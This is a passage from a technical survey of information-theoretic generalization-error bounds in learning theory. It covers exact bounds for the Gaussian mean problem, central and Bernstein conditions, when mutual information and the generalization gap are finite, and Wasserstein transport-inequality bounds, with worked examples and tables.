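This exceeds the true value by a factor of n log(n/(n−1)), or about 1 + 1/(2n). The table compares the bounds for d = 1, v = 1 and n = 100.

| Quantity with the tail condition | Limit on gen |
|---|---|
| Whole loss, with I(S;W) | infinite |
| Whole loss, with I(W;Z_i) | 0.143 |
| Loss minus L_μ(w), with I(W;Z_i) | 0.137 |
| Interaction term, with I(W;Z_i) | 0.0201 |
| True value of gen | 0.0200 |

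Subtracting L_μ(w) alone, as in the repaired 2017 proof, barely helps, because the term that causes the trouble depends on z.

### An exact bound

*Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem* (Zhou, Tian and Liu, 2023) removes the remaining excess by applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to L_μ(W) − l(W,Z_i) separately for each value of Z_i. With Z_i fixed, any term that depends only on z is constant and drops out of the CGF.

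They also replace the distribution of W by a reference distribution, which can be any distribution independent of Z_i. For the sample mean they choose the distribution that W would have if the i-th example were exactly m. In one dimension this is normal with mean m and variance (n−1)v/n². If the example is actually z, the variance is the same and the mean moves by (z − m)/n, so the relative entropy is

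(z − m)² / (2(n−1)v).

As a function of w, L_μ(w) − l(w,z) is linear with slope 2(z − m), and its CGF under the reference distribution is 2t²(z − m)²(n−1)v/n². Minimising over t gives a bound of 2(z − m)²/n for each z. The average of this bound over z is 2v/n, which equals the true gap because the Donsker–Varadhan formula holds with equality for a linear function and two normal distributions with the same variance.

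The paper also gives two versions that use the actual distribution of W as the reference, so that mutual information appears, but both contain errors. The version that conditions on Z_i is (2v/n)√((n−1) log(n/(n−1))), which is slightly less than the true gap and so cannot be an upper bound. The variance of W is v/n, not (n−1)v/n², and correcting it changes the factor n−1 under the root to n. The corrected bound is 0.0201 for n = 100.

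For the version without conditioning on Z_i, the paper reports a limit of order 1/n^(1−δ) for any δ between 0 and 1/2. But the CGF in this version is close to v²t² for small t, because it still contains the square of Z_i. The smallest value of the bound is then about v√(2/n), which is the 0.137 in the table.

The exact result also holds when the algorithm returns any weighted average of the examples plus independent normal noise, and the true gap is still 2v/n. However, t must be allowed to differ between examples. If the algorithm returns the first example plus noise, using the same t for every example gives a bound of order 1/√n.

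The direct bound can also be loose when coordinates have different variances. For two independent coordinates with variances 1 and 9, it is 25.6/n, while the true gap is 20/n. Zhou and colleagues recover the exact value by splitting the loss into one term per coordinate, each with its own relative entropy and t.

*f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error* (2022) also matches the exact gap, using bounds on the variance of W and on I(W;Z_i). In one dimension, if Z is normal with variance v and I(W;Z) is at most R nats, then no estimate of Z from W has a mean squared error below ve^(−2R). The squared correlation between W and Z is therefore at most 1 − e^(−2R). For the sample mean, R = ½ log(n/(n−1)) makes this bound 1/n, so the covariance is at most v/n and the gap is at most 2v/n. This argument relies on normal data. For other distributions,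 the entropy of Z gives a lower bound on the error that is below v even at R = 0, so the bound on the correlation does not go to zero as R does.

Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, had earlier reached the order 1/n, though with a looser constant, by approximating the output in successively finer steps.

### Conditions on the excess loss

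Outside such solvable problems, the interaction term may be hard to isolate. Wu and colleagues work with the excess loss

r(w,z) = l(w,z) − l(w*,z),

where w* is a hypothesis with the smallest population risk. The subtracted term depends on z alone, so gen is the same for r and l. For the sample mean, r(w,z) = ‖w − m‖² − 2(w − m)·(z − m), which is the interaction term plus a small term in w.

In this problem, the average of e^(−t·r(W',Z')) is 1 at t = 1/(2v), so the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives gen ≤ vd(1/n + log(n/(n−1))). Wu and colleagues use a looser bound on the CGF and get √8·v/(n−1) for d = 1. For n = 100 and v = 1, their bound is 0.029 and the true value is 0.020, but both are of order 1/n.

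They then propose a condition that removes the square root altogether. For constants η > 0 and 0 < c ≤ 1, the (η,c)-central condition is

log E exp(−η r(W',Z')) ≤ −cη E[r(W',Z')],

where the expected excess loss on the right must be positive and finite. By Jensen's inequality, the left-hand side is never below −ηE[r(W',Z')]. The condition limits how far above this value the random variation in r can raise it. For a sub-Gaussian r, the rise is at most η²σ²/2, so the condition holds with a fixed η and c if σ² shrinks in proportion to the expected excess loss.

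To see what the condition gives, apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to −η r for each pair (W,Z_i):

−η E[r(W,Z_i)] ≤ I(W;Z_i) − cη E[r(W',Z')].

Averaging over the examples and rearranging yields

E[r(W',Z')] ≤ (1/c) E[r_S(W)] + (1/(cηn)) Σ_i I(W;Z_i),

where r_S(W) is the average of r over the training set. The left-hand side is the expected excess risk, the amount by which the output's population risk exceeds that of w*. Subtracting E[r_S(W)] from both sides gives

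gen ≤ ((1−c)/c) E[r_S(W)] + (1/(cηn)) Σ_i I(W;Z_i).

An algorithm that minimises the training risk does at least as well on the training set as w*, so r_S(W) is at most zero and the first term can be dropped. The bound is then proportional to the average information per example, so it is of order 1/n whenever I(W;Z_i) is.

It matters that the condition is on the excess loss. If the loss itself satisfies the same inequality, the first term contains the training loss instead, which may not be small. For the sample mean with fixed η and c, this bound approaches v(1−c)/c rather than zero.

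### Which problems meet the condition

Several older assumptions imply the central condition. The Bernstein condition requires that

E[r(W',Z')²] ≤ B · (E[r(W',Z')])^β for some β between 0 and 1.

Suppose that β = 1, so that E[r²] ≤ B E[r], and that r is never below −b. For x ≤ 1, e^x is at most 1 + x + (e−2)x². If η ≤ 1/b, we can set x = −ηr and take expectations, which shows that log E e^(−ηr) is at most −ηE[r](1 − (e−2)ηB). The central condition therefore holds with c = 1/2 for η up to the smaller of 1/b and 1/(2B(e−2)).

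For smaller β, Wu and colleagues obtain bounds of order I(W;Z_i)^(1/(2−β)). If the information is of order 1/n, the bound is of order 1/√n at β = 0 and 1/n at β = 1. The exponent depends on β because the gap is roughly the square root of the product of the information and the variance of r, and the Bernstein condition makes this variance smaller as the excess risk falls.

For log loss, the weaker inequality E e^(−ηr) ≤ 1 holds with η = 1 if the hypothesis space contains the true model, because e^(−r) is then a ratio of likelihoods. This is the case c = 0, which gives no bound on its own. Adding the witness condition makes c positive. The condition requires a fixed share of the expected excess loss to come from cases where r is at most some constant u, which excludes hypotheses that are bad only because of events too rare to appear in the training data.

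Earlier work often imposed such requirements on every hypothesis in the space, but here they need to hold only on average over the hypotheses the algorithm returns.

Wu and colleagues check the condition in four problems:

- For the mean of normal data in one dimension, η = 1/(8v) and c = 1/2 are valid once n is large enough, and the bound is 7v/n, against a true gap of 2v/n.
- For a normal variable with variance 1 and mean 1, when the only candidate means are 1 and −1, the gap is √(8/(πn))·e^(−n/2). The information is also exponentially small, so the bound decays at the same rate, much faster than 1/n.
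- For linear regression with fixed inputs, normal noise of variance v and squared loss, η = 1/(4v) and c = 1/2 are valid. The true gap is 2v/n, and the bound is of order 1/n if no single input dominates the others.
- For logistic regression with two features and weights of norm below 3, they ran 500 simulations at each sample size from 50 to 500. With η = 0.8 they estimated c at about 0.385, and it did not depend on n.

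The logistic result is the least certain of the four. The estimated bound and the true gap both appeared to shrink like 1/n, but the bound depends on numerical estimates of mutual information, which the paper says need more rigorous study.

The condition fails when several hypotheses are equally good. If the data in the second problem have mean zero, the candidates 1 and −1 have the same population risk, so the expected excess loss is zero. The algorithm still chooses between them by the sign of the sample mean, and log E e^(−ηr) = log(½ + ½e^(8η²)) is positive for every η > 0. The condition also fails when an algorithm picks the largest of k variables with equal means. Wu and colleagues consider exact ties rare, but suggest that they may be relevant to deep learning, where training can end at many different solutions with very low excess risk.

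In the problem with two tied candidates the gap is √(8/(πn)), which is 0.16 for n = 100. Yet each example contributes only about 1/(πn) nats of information, the same order as in mean estimation. The two problems differ in the interaction term −2wz. Here W' is always 1 or −1, so this term is normal with standard deviation 2 under the product distribution, however large n is. The sub-Gaussian bound √(2 × 4 × I(W;Z_i)) is then about √(8/(πn)), which matches the true gap to leading order. Because the gap itself scales as the square root of the information, no condition on the tails could remove the square root from the bound in this problem.

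## When do the two sides of the bound exist?

The 2017 theorem bounds gen in terms of I(S;W). Gen is an expectation, so it exists only if the random variable inside it is measurable and integrable. The mutual information is always defined, but it is infinite for many ordinary algorithms.

### What gen requires

The training loss l(W,Z_1) must be a random variable, so that an event such as "the loss exceeds 2" has a probability. This requires the loss to be jointly measurable in w and z, and measurability in each argument separately is not enough. Let the data be uniform on [0,1], let the hypotheses be the points of [0,1], and let N be a non-measurable subset of [0,1]. Define l(w,z) = 1 if w = z and z lies in N, and 0 otherwise. Each hypothesis has zero loss except possibly at one point, so its population risk is zero. But if the algorithm returns its first example, its loss on that example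 is 1 exactly when Z_1 lies in N, which has no probability. Constructing N takes the axiom of choice, and no loss used in practice behaves like this. The 0–1 loss of a cut-off rule is jointly measurable, as is any loss on a Euclidean hypothesis space that is measurable in z and continuous in w.

The algorithm must be a Markov kernel, as Xu and Raginsky assume. It must assign every training set s a probability distribution over hypotheses, and the probability of any measurable set of hypotheses must be a measurable function of s. Data and output then have a joint distribution. Measurability is again harmless, but the requirement of an output for every s fails for some methods used in practice. Logistic regression, for example, fits class probabilities by minimising the log loss. If a hyperplane perfectly separates the two classes in the training set, scaling up the weights keeps lowering the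 training loss, so the loss has no minimiser. The rule "return the minimiser" then has no output, and the theory covers only versions that stop early or penalise large weights.

The population risk must be finite for every hypothesis, except for a set that the algorithm returns with probability zero. Suppose the insurer whose claims have a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 switches from absolute to squared loss. The claims have infinite variance, so every prediction has infinite population risk, while every training risk is finite. Gen is therefore infinite even for an algorithm that ignores the data. As with the absolute loss, subtracting a function of the claim alone, here z², makes the population risk finite.

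Finally, the difference L_μ(W) − L_S(W) must be integrable. Gen is the expectation of this difference, so it can exist even when the expected population risk and the expected training risk are both infinite. Suppose the loss is |w − z|, the data have a finite mean, and the algorithm ignores the data and returns a Cauchy variable. Both expected risks are then infinite, so their difference is undefined. But |w − z| differs from L_μ(w) by at most |z| + E|Z| for every w, so L_μ(W) − L_S(W) is integrable. Gen is zero because the algorithm ignores the data.

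Xu and Raginsky define gen as the expectation of the difference, then rewrite it as E[L_S(W')] − E[L_S(W)]. Bu and colleagues do the same for one example at a time. The rewritten form is undefined if both expectations are infinite. Keeping L_μ(w) inside the function, as in the repaired proof, avoids this. However, a finite gen is of little use in such cases, because we can't use it to say anything about new data when the training risk is infinite.

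### Integrability from an exponential moment

The tail condition used to bound gen also ensures that gen exists if the information is finite. For distributions P and Q and a function f, if D(P||Q) is finite and E_Q[e^(λ|f|)] is finite for some λ > 0, then E_P|f| is finite.

The proof uses Young's inequality: for a ≥ 0 and any real b,

ab ≤ a log a − a + e^b.

This holds because, for fixed a > 0, the expression ab − e^b is largest at b = log a, where it equals a log a − a. Since D(P||Q) is finite, P has a density p = dP/dQ. Put a = p and b = λ|f|, then average over Q:

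λE_P|f| = E_Q[p·λ|f|] ≤ E_Q[p log p] − E_Q[p] + E_Q[e^(λ|f|)] = D(P||Q) − 1 + E_Q[e^(λ|f|)].

Every term on the right is finite, which completes the proof.

The absolute value is needed because an exponential moment of u controls only its positive part. Léonard (2011), in *Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition*, uses the same inequality but claims that every function u with E_Q[e^u] finite is integrable. This fails when P = Q and u = −X, where X is non-negative with an infinite mean, because e^u never exceeds 1 but u is not integrable. *Transport Inequalities. A Survey* (2010) avoids the problem by also requiring, in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, that the negative part of the function has a finite mean under P.

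For the 2017 theorem, let P be the joint distribution, Q the product distribution and f(s,w) = L_μ(w) − L_s(w). Since e^(λ|f|) ≤ e^(λf) + e^(−λf), the uniform sub-Gaussian condition gives

E_Q[e^(λ|f|)] ≤ 2e^(λ²σ²/(2n)).

So gen exists whenever I(S;W) is finite. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to λ|f| and choosing the best λ then gives

E|L_μ(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ √(2σ²(I(S;W) + log 2)/n),

which is Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average absolute difference. The log 2 comes from the factor 2, the price of controlling both tails at once.

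If the information is infinite, gen can be infinite even when the tail condition holds. Suppose the training set is a single example, which is an infinite sequence of independent standard normal numbers z_1, z_2, ..., and hypothesis j has loss −z_j. The algorithm draws a positive number T from a distribution with infinite mean and returns the first j for which z_j exceeds T. Every hypothesis satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = 1 and has population risk zero, but the expected training risk is minus infinity, so gen is infinite.

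### Least squares with two or three examples

Gen can also be infinite in a very ordinary problem. Suppose y = βx + noise, where x is standard normal and the noise is normal with variance s² and independent of x. Least squares without an intercept estimates the slope by

W = (x_1y_1 + ... + x_ny_n) / (x_1² + ... + x_n²).

The loss is (y − wx)², so the population risk of a slope w is s² + (w − β)². Given the x values, W − β is normal with mean zero and variance s²/(x_1² + ... + x_n²). The sum of squares has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, and the mean of its reciprocal is 1/(n−2) if n ≥ 3 and infinite if n ≤ 2. Hence, for n ≥ 3,

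E[L_μ(W)] = s²(1 + 1/(n−2)) = s²(n−1)/(n−2).

Fitting one slope removes one degree of freedom from the n squared training errors, so E[L_S(W)] = s²(n−1)/n for every n. Subtracting this from the expected population risk gives gen = 2s²(n−1)/(n(n−2)).

| n | Expected population risk | Expected training risk | gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | infinite | 0.5 s² | infinite |
| 3 | 2 s² | 0.667 s² | 4s²/3 ≈ 1.333 s² |
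| 10 | 1.125 s² | 0.9 s² | 0.225 s² |
| 100 | 1.010 s² | 0.99 s² | 0.020 s² |

With two examples, both x values are sometimes so close to zero that the noise determines the slope almost completely. The sum x_1² + x_2² has density 1/2 at zero, so the average of its reciprocal diverges.

The population risks in the table agree with an exact formula that Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) prove for least squares with p normal features in *Two models of double descent for weak features*. The paper studies why test error often peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, n, then falls again as more features are added. In its model, the expected risk is infinite when p is n−1, n or n+1. With 100 features, this happens at 99, 100 and 101 examples, so it is not limited to tiny samples such as n = 2.

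At n = 2 the expected excess risk is infinite, but the average over N simulated training sets is always finite and grows with N, roughly like (s²/2) log N. The growth comes from the heavy tail of the excess risk (W − β)², which exceeds us² with probability 1 − √(u/(1+u)), or about 1/(2u) for large u. Its median is s²/3, but it exceeds 100s² for about one training set in 200.

Here every fixed slope w has a finite risk L_μ(w), and its loss is L_μ(w) times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, so E[e^(λl(w,Z))] is finite for λ < 1/(2L_μ(w)). The loss is not sub-Gaussian for any w, so the 2017 theorem does not apply. A sub-exponential condition with the same constants for every w would be enough for gen to exist once the information is finite, but no such constants exist because the range of valid λ shrinks to zero as the slope grows. The averaged condition also fails at n = 2,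 because W' has such heavy tails that l(W',Z') has an infinite mean. If the algorithm clipped its slopes to [−R, R], the same constants would work for every hypothesis, and gen would be finite with two examples or even one.

I(S;W) is infinite, but this does not cause the infinite gap. Adding independent standard normal noise to the slope makes I(S;W) finite, raises the expected training risk only to s²/2 + 1, and leaves the expected population risk infinite. Even without the noise, each example on its own carries little information about W. For n = 2, W is normal given Z_1 and x_2, and comparing its conditional entropy with the entropy of W shows that I(W;Z_1) is at most 0.95 nats.

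At n = 3 the uniform and averaged conditions fail in the same way, although gen is finite. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for gen to exist. A bound that requires an exponential moment gives no guarantee for this problem at any sample size.

### Why the mutual information can be infinite

P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Without this property D(P||Q) is infinite, and a simple inequality explains why. Let A be an event with Q(A) > 0, and apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the function that equals log(1 + 1/Q(A)) on A and zero elsewhere. Its exponential average under Q is at most 2, so

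P(A) ≤ (log 2 + D(P||Q)) / log(1 + 1/Q(A)).

*Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) lists this as a standard consequence of the entropy inequality. If P(A) = 1 and Q(A) = e^(−100), then D(P||Q) is at least 99.3. If Q(A) = 0, the function can take any value on A without changing its exponential average under Q, so D(P||Q) can be finite only if P(A) = 0.

A deterministic algorithm produces such an event. Let A be the set of pairs (s,w) in which w is the output for s. The real pair (S,W) always lies in A. Under the product distribution, W' would have to equal the output for an unrelated training set, which has probability zero if W has a continuous distribution. I(S;W) is therefore infinite for the sample mean, the least-squares slope and any other deterministic rule with a continuous output. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) notes the same problem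 for deterministic neural networks with sigmoid activations and continuous inputs.

I(S;W) can be infinite even if an algorithm is deterministic only a small fraction of the time. Bu and colleagues consider standard normal data in the plane, hypotheses on the unit circle and the loss −⟨w,z⟩. The best hypothesis on the training set points in the direction of the average example, and its gap is √(π/(2n)). A second algorithm returns this direction with probability 0.05 and otherwise rotates it by a uniformly random angle, which makes the output independent of the data. Its gap is 20 times smaller, or 0.0063 for n = 100. I(S;W) is still infinite because the output points in the direction of the average example with probability 0.05 under the joint distribution, but with probability zero under the product of the marginals.

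With finitely or countably many hypotheses, the joint distribution is always absolutely continuous with respect to the product of the marginals. The mutual information I(S;W) is also finite when there are finitely many hypotheses, but it can be infinite when there are countably infinitely many. For example, if one training example is an integer k ≥ 2 with probability proportional to 1/(k log²k), an algorithm that returns this integer has I(S;W) = H(W) = ∞.

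If the hospital placed the cut-off at one of the observed marker levels, and these levels were continuous, the information would be infinite. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, point out that a single continuous data point contains infinite information, although revealing one point does no harm to generalisation. On a computer the information is finite, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. A model with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each can carry up to about 22,000 nats. At that maximum, the bound for a 0–1 loss falls below 1 only with more than about 11,000 examples.

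Some bounds need more than a finite I(S;W). *The Method of Gaps* (2024) gives an exact formula for gen that involves the sum of the mutual information and the lautum information, which is the relative entropy defining the mutual information with its arguments swapped. The formula assumes absolute continuity in both directions. The hospital example satisfies this in only one direction, because the product distribution gives positive probability to pairs of a batch of records and a losing cut-off, which the hospital's deterministic rule never produces.

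Researchers have several ways to avoid an infinite information term:

- **One example at a time.** As the sample mean showed, I(W;Z_i) can be finite when I(S;W) is not, because the other n−1 examples act as noise to anyone who knows only Z_i.
- **Added noise.** Normal noise added to an output with finite variance makes I(S;W) finite, but the algorithm then returns a less accurate hypothesis.
- **Quantisation.** Xu and Raginsky round hypotheses from a d-dimensional ball of radius B to a grid with error at most 1/√n, which limits the information to d log(2B√(dn)), although the bound then covers the rounded hypothesis and not the original.
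- **Other distances.** *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) uses distances that depend on how far apart hypotheses are, which stay finite on a bounded space even where densities do not exist, and assumes a loss that is Lipschitz in the hypothesis.

Steinke and Zakynthinou's own remedy, conditional mutual information, is at most n log 2 for every algorithm.

### Conditions that papers state briefly

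Many proofs use a regular conditional distribution, which assigns to each value of one variable a probability distribution for the other. Lugosi and Neu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis*, assume in a footnote that these exist. The distribution of W given S needs no such assumption, because the algorithm is a Markov kernel, and averaging this kernel over the other examples gives the distribution of W given Z_i. Only the distribution of the data given the output needs a condition on the space.

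The usual condition is that the spaces are standard Borel, meaning that they have the same measurable structure as a Borel subset of [0,1]. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues omit the word "Borel" from their definition, which would then include the classical counterexamples, where no regular conditional distribution exists. Their examples are correct and include finite sets, Euclidean spaces and separable Hilbert spaces, so a data set of real numbers and a vector of weights always qualify. The condition can fail when the hypothesis space contains all functions on an interval and its measurable structure comes from the functions' values at individual points. It holds if the space is restricted to continuous functions.

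A supremum over uncountably many hypotheses may not be measurable. Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound for unbounded losses contains the average of sup_w l(w,Z')², and one by Lugosi and Neu contains the second moment of sup_w |l(w,Z) − L_μ(w)|. For the loss built from the irregular set N, the supremum of l(w,z) over w is 1 on N and 0 elsewhere, so it is not measurable. On standard Borel spaces, however, the supremum of a jointly Borel loss has a well-defined expectation, and if the loss is continuous in w, a countable dense set of hypotheses gives the same supremum. In practice, then, the expectations in these bounds are well defined but often infinite. For the squared loss (w − z)² with w ranging over the whole line, both suprema are infinite for almost every z.

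Papers that use Wasserstein distances usually assume a Polish space, which is a complete metric space with a countable dense subset. The assumption ensures that an optimal way to move the probability mass exists when the Wasserstein distance is finite, and that the dual formula behind the bounds holds. Euclidean space with its ordinary distance is Polish. The discrete metric, in which any two different points are at distance 1, turns the Wasserstein distance into total variation, but an uncountable space with this metric has no countable dense subset. The dual formula still holds for the discrete metric on Euclidean space if the ordinary distance determines which sets are measurable.

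The Gibbs algorithm returns w with probability proportional to Q(w)e^(−βL_s(w)), where Q is a fixed probability distribution and a larger β makes the output follow the data more closely. This defines a distribution only if the normaliser E_Q[e^(−βL_s(W))] is positive and finite. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) lists finiteness as a condition of the underlying variational formula. If the loss is non-negative and the training risk is finite, the normaliser is positive and at most 1.

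The normaliser can be infinite if Q is flat over all of Euclidean space, a common choice in Bayesian statistics. In logistic regression with separable classes, the training loss tends to zero along a cone of directions, so e^(−βL_s(w)) tends to 1 over an infinite volume. A normal Q, which corresponds to a penalty on large weights, makes the normaliser finite. Losses that take negative values can also make the normaliser infinite, even when Q is a probability distribution. If the loss is −wz on the real line and Q has density e^(−|w|)/2, the normaliser is finite only for training sets whose average is smaller than 1/β in absolute value.

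## What does a loss that is Lipschitz or smooth in the data guarantee?

The tail conditions so far restrict the distribution of l(w,Z) directly. That distribution depends on how widely the data spread and on how fast the loss changes as an example moves, and it is often easier to check these separately. A loss is Lipschitz in the data with constant L if, for every hypothesis w and all examples z and z',

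|l(w,z) − l(w,z')| ≤ L·d(z,z'),

where d is a distance between examples. The absolute loss |w − z| has L = 1. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w·u)), where u is the feature vector multiplied by the label 1 or −1, has L = ‖w‖, so a single constant covers all hypotheses only if the weights are bounded.

A loss that is L-Lipschitz in the data stretches the data's tails by at most a factor of L, but it can leave them heavy. For example, the loss |w − Z| is 1-Lipschitz in Z, but if Z is lognormal, it has no exponential moment for any w. The Lipschitz condition is therefore useful only with an assumption about the data.

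### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions ν and μ by the least average distance over which probability mass must move to turn one into the other:

W_1(ν,μ) = inf E[d(X,Y)],

where the infimum is over all joint distributions of pairs (X,Y) in which X has distribution ν and Y has distribution μ. The subscript separates the distance from the output W. For two normal distributions with the same variance, W_1 is the distance between their means.

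Relative entropy does not depend on how far apart points are. If ν puts all its mass at 0 and μ puts all its mass at 0.01, then D(ν||μ) is infinite but W_1 is only 0.01. Conversely, two distributions can have a tiny relative entropy but a large Wasserstein distance, as the earlier Pareto distribution and its mixture with a far tail do.

For any pair (X,Y) and any function f with Lipschitz constant 1, E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] is at most E[d(X,Y)]. No such function can therefore have averages under ν and μ that differ by more than W_1(ν,μ). The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem adds that some functions come as close to this limit as we like:

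W_1(ν,μ) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of (E_ν[f] − E_μ[f]).

The theorem needs both distributions to have a finite average distance from some fixed point.

### Transport inequalities

A distribution μ satisfies the transport inequality T1(c) if, for every distribution ν,

W_1(ν,μ) ≤ √(2c·D(ν||μ)).

Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze proved in 1999 that T1(c) holds exactly when f(Z) is sub-Gaussian with parameter √c for every 1-Lipschitz function f. By duality, T1(c) means that E_ν[f] and E_μ[f] differ by at most √(2c·D(ν||μ)) for every such f and every ν. As shown earlier using the Gibbs variational principle, this bound holds for a single f and all ν exactly when f(Z) is √c-sub-Gaussian under μ.

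Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues extend the theorem beyond the square-root form to any convex upper bound ψ on the CGF. They show that every 1-Lipschitz function has a CGF of at most ψ if and only if W_1(ν,μ) ≤ ψ*⁻¹(D(ν||μ)) for every ν.

If all examples lie within distance B of each other, a 1-Lipschitz function takes values in an interval of length at most B. It is therefore sub-Gaussian with parameter B/2, so c = B²/4 is valid for any data distribution.

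For normal data with variance v in each coordinate, c = v in any number of dimensions. This follows from a stronger inequality that Michel Talagrand proved in 1996. Let W_2(ν,μ) be the square root of the least average squared distance, which is never smaller than W_1. Talagrand's inequality is

W_2(ν,μ)² ≤ 2v·D(ν||μ).

In one dimension the proof is short. Let X be standard normal, and let x + θ(x) be the increasing function that turns X into a variable with distribution ν. Changing variables in the density gives

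D(ν||μ) = E[Xθ(X) + θ(X)²/2 − log(1 + θ'(X))].

For a standard normal X, integration by parts shows that E[Xθ(X)] = E[θ'(X)]. Hence

D(ν||μ) = E[θ(X)²]/2 + E[θ'(X) − log(1 + θ'(X))].

The last term is never negative, and E[θ(X)²] is the average squared distance that this function moves the mass. This proves the inequality for v = 1, and rescaling gives it for every v. The constant can't be smaller, because when the mean shifts by m, the relative entropy is m²/(2v) and both sides equal m².

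Other data on the real line allow a cruder estimate. Let K be the CGF of Z. For every 1-Lipschitz f, Jensen's inequality gives

E exp(t(f(Z) − E[f(Z)])) ≤ E exp(t(f(Z) − f(Z'))).

Since f(Z) − f(Z') is symmetric and no larger in absolute value than Z − Z', the right-hand side is at most E exp(t(Z − Z')). So the CGF of f(Z) is at most K(t) + K(−t). If Z is sub-Gaussian with parameter s, then T1 holds with c = 2s², which is twice the best constant for normal data. If Z has exponential tails, every Lipschitz loss is sub-exponential.

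The function f(z) = z is itself 1-Lipschitz, so on the real line T1 holds for some c exactly when the data are sub-Gaussian.

### From the data to the generalisation error

Let μ_i(w) be the distribution of the i-th training example given that the algorithm returned w. An example that had no influence on the output has μ_i(w) = μ. For each w, the i-th term of gen compares the average of l(w,·) under μ with its average under μ_i(w). If the loss is Lipschitz in the data with constant L, duality gives

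|gen| ≤ (L/n) Σ_i E[W_1(μ_i(W), μ)].

According to Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, Lopez and Jog published a bound of this kind in 2018. It compares whole training sets, summing distances over the examples. The version above is never larger, because any way of moving one training set onto another also moves each example. *Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) contains versions for single examples and for random subsets of the training set, and allows any metric under which the loss is Lipschitz. *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* measures distances between hypotheses, but includes a remark that its argument also works for a loss that is Lipschitz in the example.

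The data-side bound does not require an exponential moment. Pairing each training example with an independent fresh one is a coupling, so the average Wasserstein distance is at most E[d(Z,Z')], where Z' is an independent copy of Z. If this mean is finite, |gen| ≤ L·E[d(Z,Z')] for every algorithm.

Under T1(c), each distance W_1(μ_i(w), μ) is at most √(2c·D(μ_i(w)||μ)). The average of this relative entropy over the output is I(W;Z_i), and the square root is concave, so

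|gen| ≤ (L/n) Σ_i √(2c·I(W;Z_i)) ≤ L√(2c·I(S;W)/n).

This is the usual mutual-information bound with σ = L√c. It follows directly from the sub-Gaussian condition on l(w,Z), so going through the Wasserstein distance adds an intermediate quantity that is never larger than the mutual-information bound.

Suppose a logistic classifier has weights of norm at most 3, and the features of the two classes are normal with variance 1 and opposite means. Multiplying each feature vector by its label turns both classes into the same normal distribution, so c = 1 and σ = 3. If an algorithm chooses among 1,000 weight vectors using 10,000 examples, |gen| is at most 3√(2 × 6.91/10,000), or about 0.112, however many features there are.

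### The sample mean with absolute loss

The sample mean shows how much the Wasserstein distance improves on mutual information and how much it still loses. Let the data be normal with variance v on the real line, and let the loss be |w − z|. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues calculate that

gen = √(2v/(πn))·(√(n+1) − √(n−1)),

which is close to 0.80√v/n for large n. Given W = w, each example is normal with mean w and variance v(n−1)/n. On the real line, the cheapest way to turn one normal distribution into another is a linear map, and averaging its cost over W gives

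E[W_1(μ_i(W), μ)] = 2√(v/π)·√(1 − √(1 − 1/n)).

| n | gen | Data-side Wasserstein bound | Bound with I(W;Z_i) and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.128 | 1.128 | infinite |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.256 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.0080 | 0.080 | 0.100 |

The table uses v = 1. With one example, the algorithm returns that example and the Wasserstein bound is exact. With more examples, the Wasserstein bound is only about 20% below the mutual-information bound. Both bounds shrink like 1/√n, while gen shrinks like 1/n.

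The excess comes from taking the worst Lipschitz function for each w. Knowing W = w shifts the distribution of an example from the true mean m towards w by about 0.1 when n = 100. The average of a function that increases steadily in z would change by the whole shift. The actual loss has its minimum at w, so the shift moves examples on one side closer to w and those on the other side further away, and the two effects nearly cancel. The corresponding bound on distances between hypotheses does have order 1/n here.

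The 2017 theorem fails for this loss only because I(S;W) is infinite. The distance between w and Z is 1-Lipschitz in z, so T1 makes it sub-Gaussian with parameter √v for every w, and its variance never exceeds v. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues say the theorem fails partly because this variance grows without limit as w moves away, but that is true of the squared distance, not the distance itself.

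### Choosing the distance

The same loss can be Lipschitz under several distances. Under the discrete metric, where any two different examples are at distance 1, a loss with values in [a,b] has Lipschitz constant b − a, even if it is discontinuous, like the 0–1 loss. W_1 becomes the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event. The space has diameter 1, so T1 holds with c = 1/4 for any data distribution. This is Pinsker's inequality, and it gives σ = (b − a)/2, the usual value for a bounded loss.

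Choosing a metric that assigns smaller distances between data points makes the data's tails lighter but raises the loss's Lipschitz constant. The loss log(1 + (w − z)²), which robust statistics uses to limit the effect of outliers, is 1-Lipschitz in the ordinary distance, but data with power-law tails do not satisfy T1 in that distance. The loss is still sub-exponential for such data because it grows only logarithmically.

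For distances between data points, a tail condition on the loss alone can't replace the condition on all Lipschitz functions. For distances between hypotheses, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive a mutual-information bound from a Wasserstein bound by assuming a bound only on the CGF of the loss. The analogous step fails for data points when the loss is min(|w − z|, 1) and the data distribution μ is Pareto. This loss is 1-Lipschitz and bounded, so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2. But a distribution ν can have tiny relative entropy with respect to μ and still be arbitrarily far from it in Wasserstein distance, because other Lipschitz functions, such as f(z) = z, have heavy tails. The mutual-information bound still holds because the loss is sub-Gaussian, but it does not follow from the Wasserstein bound.

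The distances are also hard to compute. Bu and colleagues object that finding exact Wasserstein distances means solving an optimal transport problem, which in general takes a lot of computation, and that the distances are hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. The data-side bound also requires the distribution of an example given each possible output, and modern models have very many possible outputs.

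### Smooth losses grow at most quadratically

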